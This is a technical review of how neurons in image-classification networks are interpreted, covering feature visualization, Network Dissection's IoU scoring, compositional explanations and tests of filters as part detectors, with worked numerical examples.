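Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualization can be completely unrelated to what a unit does with photographs. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualization shows a doughnut. A small added classifier distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that arise during visualization. It passes on only the signal from a feather unit for photographs, and only the signal from an existing doughnut unit for artificial images. When they did this to every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

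Their second method needs no classifier. Visualizations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the method adds a component that stays inactive until the activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. It gave all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary network, since the networks researchers normally study are unlikely to have been sabotaged. They visualized units in GoogLeNet's last layer, where each unit stands for a known class, and compared the activations that the visualizations and photographs caused in earlier layers. In the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a visualization of "cat" were about as different from those for photographs of cats as the activations for photographs of different classes are from each other.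 The similarity rose only in the last third, so the network seems to process visualizations and photographs differently even when it reaches the same output. This test covered only units for whole classes, so it doesn't show how well visualizations work for part filters in the middle of a network.

They also proved that visualization cannot come with a general guarantee. Suppose we know which images activate a unit most and least, and how strong both activations are. There is always another possible unit that fits these facts equally well but behaves very differently on other images. Without knowing more about the unit, we can't even be sure whether its activation on a new image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

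The proof concerns what we can rule out, not what is typical. Participants who score 82 per cent with visualizations are clearly learning something from them. But the proof's reasoning also applies to top photographs, because two filters can agree on their ten strongest images and differ on all the rest. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network and suggest hypotheses, but not to confirm those hypotheses. They advise combining visualizations with photographs and other methods.

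### From the top ten to the rest

It is easy to see how a filter's strongest responses could give the wrong idea of the others. A filter in a deep layer adds up evidence from earlier filters. Suppose that fur adds 3 to a filter's activation and a pair of dark spots adds 2, and that the filter responds to 1,000 patches in a collection of photographs:

| Patch | Fur | Dark spots | Activation | Number of patches |
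|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | Yes | Yes | 5 | 100 |
| Dog's flank | Yes | No | 3 | 600 |
| Coat buttons | No | Yes | 2 | 300 |

The filter's 100 strongest responses all fall on heads, but heads make up only 10 per cent of its responses overall. "Fur" would better describe what usually activates it.

Real filters can change more abruptly than this. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a filter in ResNet-50 that responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. Another filter responds to birds at every level of activation, but the kind of bird varies with the level.

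Zimmermann and colleagues found that people understand a filter much less well when tested on images that activate it less strongly. In their main experiment, workers chose between two photographs from the extremes of the filter's activation range. For two of the networks, they repeated the test with less extreme photographs, from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation, and kept the examples the same. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and it was close to chance when the examples were visualizations. Filters that were easy to understand in the original test were not reliably easy to understand in the repeated tests.

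The drop on the harder test must be partly because the two photographs are more alike in how strongly they activate the filter. But a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the filter more than 99 per cent of photographs do. If people can't tell that it activates the filter strongly, they don't know much about how the filter behaves in general.

### Do the strongest activations matter most?

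One defense of using top images is that weak responses may not matter to the network. In the example above, the next layer could subtract 3 from the filter's output and replace negative results with zero. A head would then produce 2, while flanks and buttons would produce 0. The network would have a perfect head detector, and the top images would show the filter's role better than the full list of its responses.

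Oikarinen and Weng tested whether the strongest activations do most of the work. They switched off each filter in ResNet-50 in turn and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and error on each of 50,000 photographs. They then ranked the photographs by how strongly they activated the filter and calculated what share of its total effect came from the top of the ranking:

| Photographs, strongest first | Share of effect, average filter | Share of effect, last group of layers |
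|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10% | 14% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 85% |

A photograph in the top 0.2 per cent by activation has seven to eight times the effect of an average one, and about ten times in the last group of layers, where filters for parts and objects are most likely. But these photographs are so rare that they account for very little of the filter's total effect. Someone who inspects the top 15 images is seeing the source of about 0.25 per cent of it.

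Two features of the measurement probably make weaker activations look more important for identifying parts than they are. Oikarinen and Weng ignored whether switching off the filter helped or harmed the network on each photograph, so small changes in both directions add up instead of cancelling out. They also ranked photographs by the filter's average activation over the whole image, so a photograph with one small head may rank low even if it activates a head filter very strongly in one place. The figures are also averages over many filters, and some filters may work like the example with the threshold. Even so, the gap is large enough that anyone who relies on the top few images should have to show that their filter is such an exception.

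The obvious remedy is to ask people about images from the filter's whole activation range, but this is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three people check every image in a dataset against one description of one unit would cost about $600. Mistakes are also a serious problem for rare concepts. Workers in the study gave the wrong answer about 13 per cent of the time. If 100 images out of 10,000 contain a lizard, workers with that error rate would correctly report a lizard in about 87 images and wrongly report one in almost 1,300.

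Their solution is to show workers mainly the most informative images, meaning those that activate the unit strongly and that an image-labelling model predicts contain the concept. They then weight each answer to correct for this uneven selection. They also combine several workers' answers, allowing for the error rate and how rare the concept is. Together, these steps cut the cost of their study from an estimated $108,000 to $720. However, the workers still judge one proposed description at a time, so someone has to think of the right one first.

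## Overlap between a filter's response and labelled regions

In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues compare each filter with all 1,197 concepts in Broden, their collection of labelled images, and keep the concept whose regions overlap most with the filter's strongest responses. No one has to guess the right description first, and the comparison is automatic, so they can run it on every filter in a large network. But the scores are hard to interpret. A filter that responds only to heads may score no more than 0.125 out of 1, and one that responds mostly to things other than beaks can still be labelled a beak detector.

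### From feature maps to a label

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the filter's feature map for each.
2. Collect the activations from all positions in all these maps, and find the value that only the top 0.5 per cent exceed. This is the filter's threshold.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image, using bilinear interpolation to fill the gaps between neighbouring activations.
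4. Mark each pixel as active if its value reaches the threshold.
5. For each concept, compute the IoU between the active pixels and the labelled pixels over the whole dataset.
6. Take the concept with the highest IoU, and keep it as the filter's label if the IoU is above 0.04.

If $M_k(x)$ is the set of active pixels of filter $k$ in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels with the label $c$, the score is

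$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

Dataset-wide IoU adds up the intersections and the unions across all images before dividing, so large regions count for more than small ones. Suppose that in a close-up, a filter's active region and a head together cover 10,000 pixels and overlap on 9,000 of them. In a second image, a distant head covers 100 pixels and the filter has no active region. The average of the two images' IoUs is 0.45, but the dataset-wide IoU is 9,000/10,100, or 0.89.

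Bau and colleagues call a filter a detector if it passes the cut-off. To compare layers or networks, they count the concepts that have at least one detector.

### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked their labels on an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of scene photographs. They used descriptions that people had written for the 2014 study of filters in scene networks, and counted a filter as interpretable if new raters agreed with its description. Raters then saw 15 images with the filter's most active regions marked, and decided whether a phrase from either a person or Network Dissection described most of the highlighted regions.

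| Layer | Interpretable filters | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Network Dissection produced an accepted label for 71 per cent of the fifth-layer filters for which people had an agreed description. The share falls to just over half of all 256 filters when the 62 without an agreed description are included.

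In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), only 16 of the 194 interpretable filters in the fifth layer were part filters. Raters accepted 75 per cent of the automatic labels for these, compared with 88 per cent of the human ones, but with only 16 filters, each one changes the percentage by about six points. The acceptance rate for automatic labels was lowest for textures, at 39 per cent. Some disagreements were over how to describe the same pattern. For example, people said one filter detected windows, while its automatic label was "chequered".

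As with any judgement from top images, the raters never saw the filter's weaker responses.

### Which networks have detectors?

In AlexNet, most detectors in the first two layers detected colours and textures, while the fifth layer had more detectors for parts and objects. Deeper networks detected more concepts. ResNet detected the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes detected more concepts than networks trained on single objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen involves recognising several things in it. Networks trained without human labels, for instance by predicting the colours of a black-and-white photograph, had many texture detectors but few object detectors.

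The number of concepts for which a layer has detectors depends partly on how many filters it has. When Bau and colleagues tripled the number of filters in AlexNet's fifth layer to 768, they found detectors for many more concepts, although the network classified scenes no better. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may favour large networks. Dividing the number of concepts by the number of filters puts VGG first.

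A network can also lose detectors without getting worse at its task. AlexNet had far fewer detectors when trained with batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training, but its accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. Randomly mixing the filters' outputs removed most detectors without losing any information.

What a filter detects can also change during training. Zhou and colleagues describe a filter that detected roads before it detected cars, which is consistent with the earlier concern that a filter responding to tarmac can be mistaken for a wheel filter.

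### Why a perfect head filter can score 0.125

Suppose the images contain 10 million pixels, and 400,000 of them belong to heads. The threshold makes about 0.5 per cent of the pixels active, which is 50,000, and 40,000 of these are on heads. Then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{40{,}000}{50{,}000 + 400{,}000 - 40{,}000} \approx 0.098.$$

Pixel-level precision is 40,000/50,000, or 0.8, and recall is 40,000/400,000, or 0.1. The filter's active pixels are mostly on heads, but its IoU is low because they cover only a small part of each head.

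It could not have covered much more. Even if all 50,000 active pixels were on heads, 350,000 head pixels would remain, and the IoU would be 50,000/400,000, or 0.125. In general, let $a$ be the share of pixels that are active and $c$ the share that belong to the concept. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller region, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one, so

$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{\min(a,c)}{\max(a,c)}.$$

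With $a$ fixed at 0.5 per cent, the ceiling depends only on the size of the concept. So does the precision that a filter needs to get past the cut-off of 0.04:

| Share of pixels in the concept | Highest possible IoU | Precision needed for an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 12% |
| 4% | 0.125 | 35% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.025 | Impossible |

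The figures also depend on which images one counts. Some collections in Broden label textures or materials but not parts, so a correct response to a head in one of their images would count as a false alarm. Bau and colleagues therefore score parts only on images with at least one labelled part. Suppose that 8,000 of the head filter's 10,000 stray pixels are in images without part labels. Leaving these images out raises precision from 0.8 to 0.95 but IoU only from 0.098 to 0.100, because most of the union consists of head pixels that the filter misses.

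The ceiling of 0.125 applies when heads cover 4 per cent of the same pixels that were used to set the threshold. The threshold comes from the whole dataset, however, so a head filter's 50,000 active pixels could all be in the images with part labels. If those images have 4 million pixels and heads cover 4 per cent of them, there are 160,000 head pixels and the ceiling rises to 0.31.

### Is 0.04 enough?

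Freiesleben objects that Bau and colleagues don't explain why an IoU cut-off of 0.04 should be enough, and that even the best examples they show have an IoU of only about 0.3. He adds that only a small fraction of ResNet's filters pass even this cut-off, and that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any of its filters.

For a concept that covers 1 per cent of the pixels, an IoU of 0.3 means that about 70 per cent of the filter's active pixels are on the concept, so the score is better than it sounds. Freiesleben's objection to the cut-off is stronger, at least for small parts. If beaks cover 0.5 per cent of the pixels, a filter can pass as a beak detector even if 92 per cent of its active pixels are on other things. A torso filter has to be much more precise to pass, because torsos are larger. One therefore can't use the same cut-off to compare how well a network detects beaks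 and torsos.

In their original paper, Bau and colleagues point out that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not which networks have more of them. This is a good defence of their comparisons between networks, but it doesn't help decide whether a single filter with an IoU of 0.05 represents beaks. A cut-off of 0.2, which some later work uses, would require a closer match for small parts, but with the same activation threshold it would also rule out every concept that covers more than 2.5 per cent of the pixels.

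Typical filters are much less precise than the head filter in the example. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) examined the last layer of ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet. The best single labels had an average IoU of 0.05, and only 14 per cent of the active pixels fell on the concept the label named. Many labels were for whole scenes, so the average for parts may be different.

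The activation threshold also affects which label a filter gets. Zhou and colleagues found that a looser threshold gave more filters general labels such as colours. One filter responded to horses and another to paintings, but with a loose enough threshold the best label for both was "brown". They prefer a tight threshold because it shows what is distinctive about each filter. But part of the change in labels must come from the highest possible overlap score, which depends on how much area the filter's response and the labelled region each cover. If brown things cover 8 per cent of the pixels and horses cover 0.5 per cent, then at a threshold of 0.5 per cent "brown" cannot score above about 0.06, while "horse" could score 1. At a threshold of 8 per cent, these limits are reversed.

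### Concepts that are not on the list

PASCAL-Part has no label for door handles, and Broden has gaps too. Zhou and colleagues mention the corner of a room, which has no label, and the leg of a wooden stool, which is more specific than Broden's labels. They also warn that whatever activates a filter may not be at the centre of its receptive field, so the enlarged feature map can be misaligned by a few pixels. This lowers IoU most for small parts. If a square 10 pixels wide is shifted sideways by three pixels, its IoU with its original position is 0.54, compared with 0.89 for a square 50 pixels wide.

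*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes a ResNet-18 filter that Network Dissection labels "bullring". The filter responds to most kinds of sports field, but Network Dissection's list of labels has no general term for them. Mu and Andreas therefore combine the existing labels with AND, OR and NOT. The resulting description begins "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court" and later excludes football fields. The IoU rises from 0.05 for "bullring" to 0.17 for a combination of ten concepts.

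The head filter shows how a combination of labels can help. Suppose that 150,000 of the 400,000 head pixels belong to cats, and that the filter is active on only 2,000 of these. "Head AND NOT cat" then covers 250,000 pixels, the filter is active on 38,000 of them, and the IoU rises from 0.098 to 0.145. The new description more accurately reflects where the filter is inactive. It also scores higher because it covers a smaller area, which raises the maximum possible IoU from 0.125 to 0.2.

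Mu and Andreas use 1,105 concepts and three connectives (AND, OR and AND NOT), which give about 12 billion formulas with three concepts. That is far too many to test, so they use beam search. They start with the ten concepts that have the highest IoU, combine each with every concept on the list, keep the ten best formulas, and repeat until they reach a maximum length.

On the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Mu and Andreas then inspected the formulas for 128 randomly chosen filters and judged that 88 of them described something meaningful:

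| What the formula describes | Filters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Things with related names | 50 | Kinds of tower |
| Things that look alike but have unrelated names | 28 | "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which share vertical rails |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | Water that isn't blue |
| At least some unrelated things | 40 | Igloos and clean rooms |

The 40 filters in the last row are polysemantic. This judgement depends heavily on who makes it. For example, the formula doesn't include vertical rails, so someone who didn't notice them would have put the vertical-rail filter in the last row too.

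Mu and Andreas used some of the formulas to predict mistakes. The filter that responds to igloos also raises the network's score for "clean room", so they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor. The network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Pasting in an igloo changes the activations of many filters, so this doesn't prove the igloo filter was responsible. However, the label "clean room" alone would not have suggested this prediction.

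### Do longer descriptions explain more?

A higher IoU for longer formulas is weak evidence that they are better explanations. The best score can't fall when the search allows ten concepts instead of one, because one-concept formulas are still available. The score is also easy to raise. If a filter has an IoU of $J$, adding "OR" and a concept that doesn't overlap with the existing description raises the IoU whenever the filter is active on more than $J/(1+J)$ of the new concept's pixels. For the head filter, this threshold is about 9 per cent. If the filter is active on 5,000 of 20,000 wheel pixels, "head OR wheel" scores 0.106, which is higher than the score for "head" alone, even though the filter is inactive on three quarters of the wheel pixels.

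Mu and Andreas also found that filters rarely share the same longer formula. With single concepts, 15 filters had the label "pool table", and only 42 per cent of labels belonged to just one filter, compared with 97 per cent with three concepts. They take this as evidence that filters are more specialised than Network Dissection suggests. They may be right, but two filters with almost identical responses could also get different formulas, because with 12 billion candidates, a difference of a few pixels can change which formula ranks first.

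*Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) proposes a score that doesn't automatically favour longer explanations. Detection accuracy is the share of images containing a concept in which the filter's active region overlaps the concept at all. Suppose 1,000 images contain heads and the filter is active on a head in 700 of them, while 500 other images contain wheels and the filter is active on a wheel in 200. Detection accuracy is 0.7 for "head" but 0.6 for "head OR wheel", because the filter detects wheels less reliably.

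In ResNet-18, the three-concept formula had a higher IoU than the single label for 99.8 per cent of the filters, but a higher detection accuracy for only 43 per cent. The results were similar for ResNet-50 and DenseNet, though in AlexNet the three-concept formula had a higher detection accuracy for 61 per cent of the filters.

Detection accuracy is a kind of recall that counts images instead of pixels, so it doesn't penalise a filter whose active region is too small to cover a large part. For Network Dissection's labels in ResNet-18, La Rosa and colleagues found that the filter was active on the concept in 58 per cent of the images that contained it, but covered only 15 per cent of the concept's pixels. (They use the name "detection accuracy" for the pixel version.) The image version isn't affected by false alarms, though, and a single overlapping pixel is enough for a hit. If the label is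 for a whole scene, any activation in an image of that scene is therefore a hit.

Makinwa and colleagues argue that their score, detection accuracy, is more informative than IoU because it correlates better with the network's accuracy. For formulas with three concepts in ResNet-18, on images where the concept was present and the filter was active, the correlation was 0.49 for detection accuracy and 0.12 for IoU. I doubt that this is a good test of a description, because a description can be correct even when the neuron it describes leads the network to wrong answers. Mu and Andreas also examined a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the neurons with the best descriptions were associated with lower accuracy. Many of these neurons responded to misleading clues, such as the word "nobody".

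Detection accuracy alone is also a poor guide to choosing a filter's description. When Makinwa and colleagues used it to choose the best candidate at each step of the search, 438 of the 512 filters ended up with a single concept, and the correlations fell. They recommend using IoU to choose the formula and detection accuracy to decide when to stop adding concepts. With this rule, about half of the filters kept a single concept.

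### Is the best formula really the best?

Beam search can miss the highest-scoring formula, because the best combination may begin with a concept that isn't among the first ten. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a way to search for the highest-scoring formula without computing every score. The method calculates limits on what a formula could score and discards the formula if the upper limit is too low.

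Suppose a filter has 50 active pixels, of which concept A covers 30 and concept B covers 25. Without checking any pixel, we know that "A OR B" covers between 30 and 50 of the active pixels, and "A AND B" covers between 5 and 25. Similar limits apply to the labelled pixels where the filter is inactive. If each pixel has only one label, we don't need these limits, because each concept's count can be added or dropped.

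La Rosa and Gilpin report that 10 to 40 per cent of the formulas produced by beam search were not optimal when the concepts overlapped, as "head", "cat" and "black" do. The exact wording of those formulas therefore reflected the search as well as the filter. Their new method fixes this by guaranteeing the formula with the highest IoU, so it will still return "head OR wheel" rather than "head" if the first scores higher by the arithmetic above.

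### Weaker activations

These descriptions all cover only the top 0.5 per cent of activations. To cover the rest, La Rosa and colleagues divided each filter's non-zero activations into five ranges by clustering similar values, then found the highest-IoU formula of up to three concepts for each range. They used estimates to rule out weak candidates, which cut the average number of formulas they had to score in full from about 40,000 to 129 per filter.

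| Activation range | Average IoU | Active pixels that the formula covers | Filters with a default formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 54% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 22% | 0% |

The last column refers to formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues found that an untrained network, whose filters have random weights, gets such formulas in every range. They conclude that when a trained filter gets such a formula in a range, it isn't responding to anything specific there.

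The lowest range therefore has the highest IoU and the least informative descriptions. A formula that covers half of every picture will overlap with about half of almost any large region, whatever the filter does. This is a serious problem when IoU is used to measure how well a filter represents something. Comparing the results with those from an untrained network is a simple safeguard, and would be useful for single labels too.

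In the higher ranges, some filters had related formulas that became more specific as the activation rose. One responded to streets in increasingly particular settings, but another went from windmills to closets to amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 filters and found that about 85 per cent responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, compared with the 31 per cent that Mu and Andreas found for the strongest activations. They warn that this judgement is subjective. A filter with five formulas also has more chances to include unrelated concepts than a filter with one. But if the judgement is right for the other 15 per cent or so, some filters respond to related concepts at every activation strength.

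La Rosa and colleagues also tested whether the labelled region was what activated the filter. They hid everything in the image except the region the formula described, and compared the filter's activations with the original ones. A similarity of 1 would mean the pattern of activations stayed the same. The average was 0.58 for the highest range of activations, so the surroundings often matter. A filter may be active on a head partly because of the grass around it, and overlap alone doesn't measure that influence.

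### Replacing the human labels

Network Dissection and its extensions need images in which someone has outlined every concept. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on how to evaluate descriptions of filters, lists this as one of their limitations. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) proposes using a segmentation model to draw the outlines instead. The user supplies a list of concepts, the model marks where each one appears, and the search for the best formula proceeds as before. On datasets that also have human labels, the results were about as good as with those labels.

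A researcher who suspects that a filter detects door handles could therefore add "door handle" to the list without outlining thousands of handles by hand. The model's mistakes would then affect the IoU. If the model often marked the whole door, a perfect door-handle filter would get a low IoU, and if it missed the same unusual handles as the filter, the IoU would be too high.

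## Testing filters as part detectors

Network Dissection starts with a filter and searches for the label that fits it best. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues started with a part, such as a cow's head, and searched for the filters that found it best. They tested the filters in AlexNet's fifth layer on the 105 parts they had kept from PASCAL-Part. Of these parts, 34 had a detector by average precision and 71 by recall, and people who looked at each filter's top images recognised 59.

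The test conditions favoured the filters. The network had first learned to classify ImageNet photographs and then to detect the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC, and the test photographs came from its training set. For each part, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues showed the network only objects of the right class, cropped with a narrow margin of background and stretched to a fixed size. A car-wheel filter was therefore never tested on images of empty streets or cows.

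### From peaks to boxes

Every local peak in a filter's feature map counts as a detection, however weak, and the activation at the peak is its score. The detection's box is at first the peak's receptive field, which in the fifth layer is a square 163 pixels wide (the 195 pixels given earlier include the pooling step that follows the layer). Suppose a filter responds reliably to cats' ears, and an ear is 30 pixels wide and 40 high. Even if the square contains the whole ear, the IoU is 1,200/26,569, or about 0.045, which is well below the 0.4 required for a hit.

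Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore gave each filter a regressor, a small formula that moves and resizes its boxes. It takes eleven numbers as input: the coordinates $c_x$ and $c_y$ of the receptive field's centre, and the three-by-three block of activations around the peak. If $\gamma$ is the list of these numbers, the new box has

$$\text{centre} = (c_x + w_1\cdot\gamma,\; c_y + w_2\cdot\gamma), \qquad \text{width} = w_3\cdot\gamma, \qquad \text{height} = w_4\cdot\gamma.$$

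To learn the weights $w_1$ to $w_4$, they paired each peak with a labelled part if the centre of the peak's receptive field lay inside the part's box. They then chose the weights that minimised the squared error, with strong activations counting for more. Each combination of a filter and a part has its own regressor, so the fifth layer alone has 26,880.

The argument for using regressors is that a filter may respond well to ears even though its receptive field is the wrong size and shape. If the ear always lies in the same place relative to the filter's peak response, a simple correction will locate it. After applying the correction, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues removed duplicate detections and calculated each filter's AP for each part. For the best single filter per part, the mean AP over all 105 parts (mAP) was 6.1 per cent with the raw receptive fields and 19.0 per cent with the regressors.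 Without regressors, the filters could detect only large parts such as torsos and the bodies of bottles.

### Pooling several filters

One filter might respond to wheels seen from the side and another to wheels seen at an angle, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also looked for groups of filters whose pooled detections gave the highest AP. With 256 filters there are too many groups to try them all, so they used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. It starts with 200 random groups of about five filters each. In each round it favours the groups with the highest AP, mixes their members, and adds or drops a few filters at random. After 100 rounds, the best groups had an mAP of 24.2 per cent and contained 19 filters on average.

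Which filters are pooled matters more than how many. Pooling all 256 gave 9.2 per cent, because the irrelevant filters added many false alarms. Pooling the filters with the best individual scores, in groups as large as those the algorithm chose, gave 18.8 per cent, no better than using one filter. The best individual filters often detect the same wheels, so pooling them brings more false alarms but few new hits.

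A pooled group can only add detections, so it can't use one filter to cancel another, as in the earlier example of wheels and plates. The 24.2 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how well the next layer could locate parts by combining the same filters with positive and negative weights.

### Thirty-four parts or seventy-one?

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues say a part "emerges" if the best group of fifth-layer filters detects it with an average precision above 30 per cent. A group that detected three in ten heads with no false positives would score about 30 per cent. By this criterion, 34 of the 105 parts emerge, most of them either large, like torsos, or useful for recognising the object, like wheels.

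Not all of the 34 parts that emerge have a filter of their own. The best single filter for cows' heads has an AP of 24.6 per cent, and cows' heads emerge only because a combination of 34 filters reaches 41.7 per cent. But for people's heads, the algorithm chose a single filter, with an AP of 58.2 per cent.

The second criterion is recall above 50 per cent, regardless of false alarms, and 71 parts meet it. At least 37 parts therefore have a group of filters that finds more than half of their instances but has an AP of 30 per cent or less. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that the filters cover many parts but also fire on other things, which makes them weak detectors. Every peak counts as a detection, however faint, which makes 50 per cent recall easier to reach.

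### How much of the work does the regressor do?

The regressors learned from the part labels, which were not used to train the network. So when a filter with a regressor detects a torso, the filter may represent the torso, or the regressor may supply the information needed to detect it.

The first layer is a good test because its filters cannot respond to a torso as such. They respond to edges, corners and colours, and their receptive fields are only 11 pixels wide. Without regressors, their AP for cows' and horses' torsos is zero. The table gives the AP of the best single filter in the first and fifth layers, with regressors, and the AP of the best fifth-layer group.

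| Part | Best filter, layer 1 | Best filter, layer 5 | Best group, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle's body | 73% | 81% | 87% |
| Horse's torso | 49% | 65% | 72% |
| Cow's torso | 43% | 65% | 79% |
| Bicycle wheel | 14% | 57% | 63% |
| Person's head | 7% | 58% | 58% |
| Cat's ear | 2% | 18% | 20% |
| Aeroplane's wing | 4% | 5% | 14% |

An edge filter with a regressor easily exceeds the 30 per cent threshold for cows' torsos. Averaged over all parts, the best first-layer filter with a regressor scores 9.0 per cent, more than the best fifth-layer filter scores without one.

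The regressor can do this because its input includes the peak's position in the crop, and the crop fits the object. Suppose the crop is 100 pixels wide and high, and the regressor always predicts a box from 20 to 80 in both directions. If a cow's torso extends from 30 to 90 across and from 30 to 80 down, the two boxes overlap by 2,500 pixels out of a union of 4,100, so the IoU is 0.61. The prediction counts as a hit although it used no information about this cow. A fixed box works much less well for an ear 10 pixels wide and high, where an error of five pixels sideways reduces the IoU to 0.33.

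Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2017), in *Objects as context for detecting their semantic parts*, later used this regularity deliberately. Their part detector predicts where a part should be from the appearance of the whole object. In a side view of a car, for example, it marks square boxes in the lower corners as likely places for wheels. Combining these predictions with information about the object's class and appearance raised mAP by five points over a detector that used only the part itself.

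Position may also partly explain why larger parts are detected better. Across the 105 parts, a part's AP has a correlation of 0.7 with its size relative to the object. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues infer that smaller parts emerge less in the network. But a guessed position is more likely to fall on a large part, so the correlation would probably be positive even if the filters represented all parts equally well.

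Although the regressor can move a box, it can't add a peak where the filter has none or change a peak's score, so a filter that fired all over a person would still produce many false alarms. The first and fifth layers also get the same kind of help, which means the difference between them must come mostly from the filters. I therefore trust the rise from 7 to 58 per cent for people's heads more than the 81 per cent for the bodies of bottles. An even better comparison would give regressors to randomly placed peaks, or to the filters of an untrained network, and count only how much the trained filters improve on them.

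All these figures are probably still somewhat optimistic, because Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues seem to have fitted the regressors and selected the filters on the same photographs they used for scoring. Some parts have barely more than ten examples, so few that a regressor with eleven inputs could fit them closely by chance.

### A test without a regressor

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, avoided boxes altogether. They used VGG-16's fourth pooling layer, which has 512 feature maps, and photographs of six kinds of vehicle with labelled points such as the wheels and the corners of the windscreen. A response is a hit if it lies within 56 pixels of the labelled point. They compared the best single filter for each point with two alternatives that use all 512 filters at once:

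| Mean AP over the labelled points | Cars | Bicycles | Motorbikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single filter | 38% | 40% | 35% |
| Best cluster of similar activation patterns | 48% | 53% | 51% |
| Classifier trained on the labels | 58% | 57% | 56% |

For car wheels, the best single filter reached an AP of 86 per cent, while the genetic algorithm's groups of about 16 AlexNet filters reached only 39 per cent, even with regressors. The networks and photographs differ, so the scoring may not account for the whole gap, but it must matter a lot. Wang and colleagues scaled the photographs so that the shorter side was 224 pixels, and a circle with a radius of 56 pixels covers about a fifth of a 224-pixel square. A filter can therefore pass their test by responding to the mudguard, whereas a box around the mudguard would usually fail the IoU test for the wheel.

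Even with this tolerance, the best single filter for a car's rear window had an AP of only 30 per cent. The trained classifier did little better, at 37 per cent, so the layer as a whole may not locate that point well. For the windscreen, the classifier reached 65 per cent and the best single filter 44 per cent, which suggests that the layer has information about windscreens that no single filter provides.

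A filter that has learned something sensible can also get a low AP. Wang and colleagues point out that a detector for side windows will probably respond to front and rear windows too. Each response then counts as a false alarm for the other two labels, so the detector gets a poor AP for all three, although "window" would describe it well. *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* (2015), an earlier study of such clusters, raises the same problem with choosing the best detector for each part.

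### What people saw in the filters

In the human experiment, annotators judged the filters without a regressor or a list of parts. For each of the 256 fifth-layer filters and each of 16 object classes, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues took the ten images of that class that activated the filter most. They darkened each image except where the filter was active and marked the strongest activation with a green square. An annotator then decided whether the bright areas showed the same concept in at least seven of the ten images. The possible answers were "semantic part", "background", "something else", "no" and "not sure". Annotators who saw a common concept also named it.

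Two expert annotators divided the 4,096 questions between them, and each also answered the questions for one of the other's classes. They chose the same answer 79 per cent of the time. Averaged over the object classes, the results were:

- 7 per cent of filters (18 of 256) matched a semantic part.
- 3 per cent matched background, such as grass, road or sky.
- 10 per cent matched something else, most often a colour or texture, but also areas such as the one between a dog's eyes and nose.
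- 78 per cent matched nothing consistent.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because "no" was by far the most common answer. Two people answering at random in these proportions would agree about 62 per cent of the time ($0.78^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.07^2 + 0.03^2$). The annotators agreed clearly more often than that, but the boundary between a part and "something else" may well be uncertain.

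The 7 per cent is the average share of filters that look like part filters when the network is shown a particular kind of object. It doesn't mean that the other 93 per cent never respond to a part. A perfect filter for cats' ears would count as a part filter for cats, but annotators would also judge its ten strongest responses to buses, which could be almost anything. If each filter specialised in one class, all 256 could be part filters and the average per class would still be only about 6 per cent.

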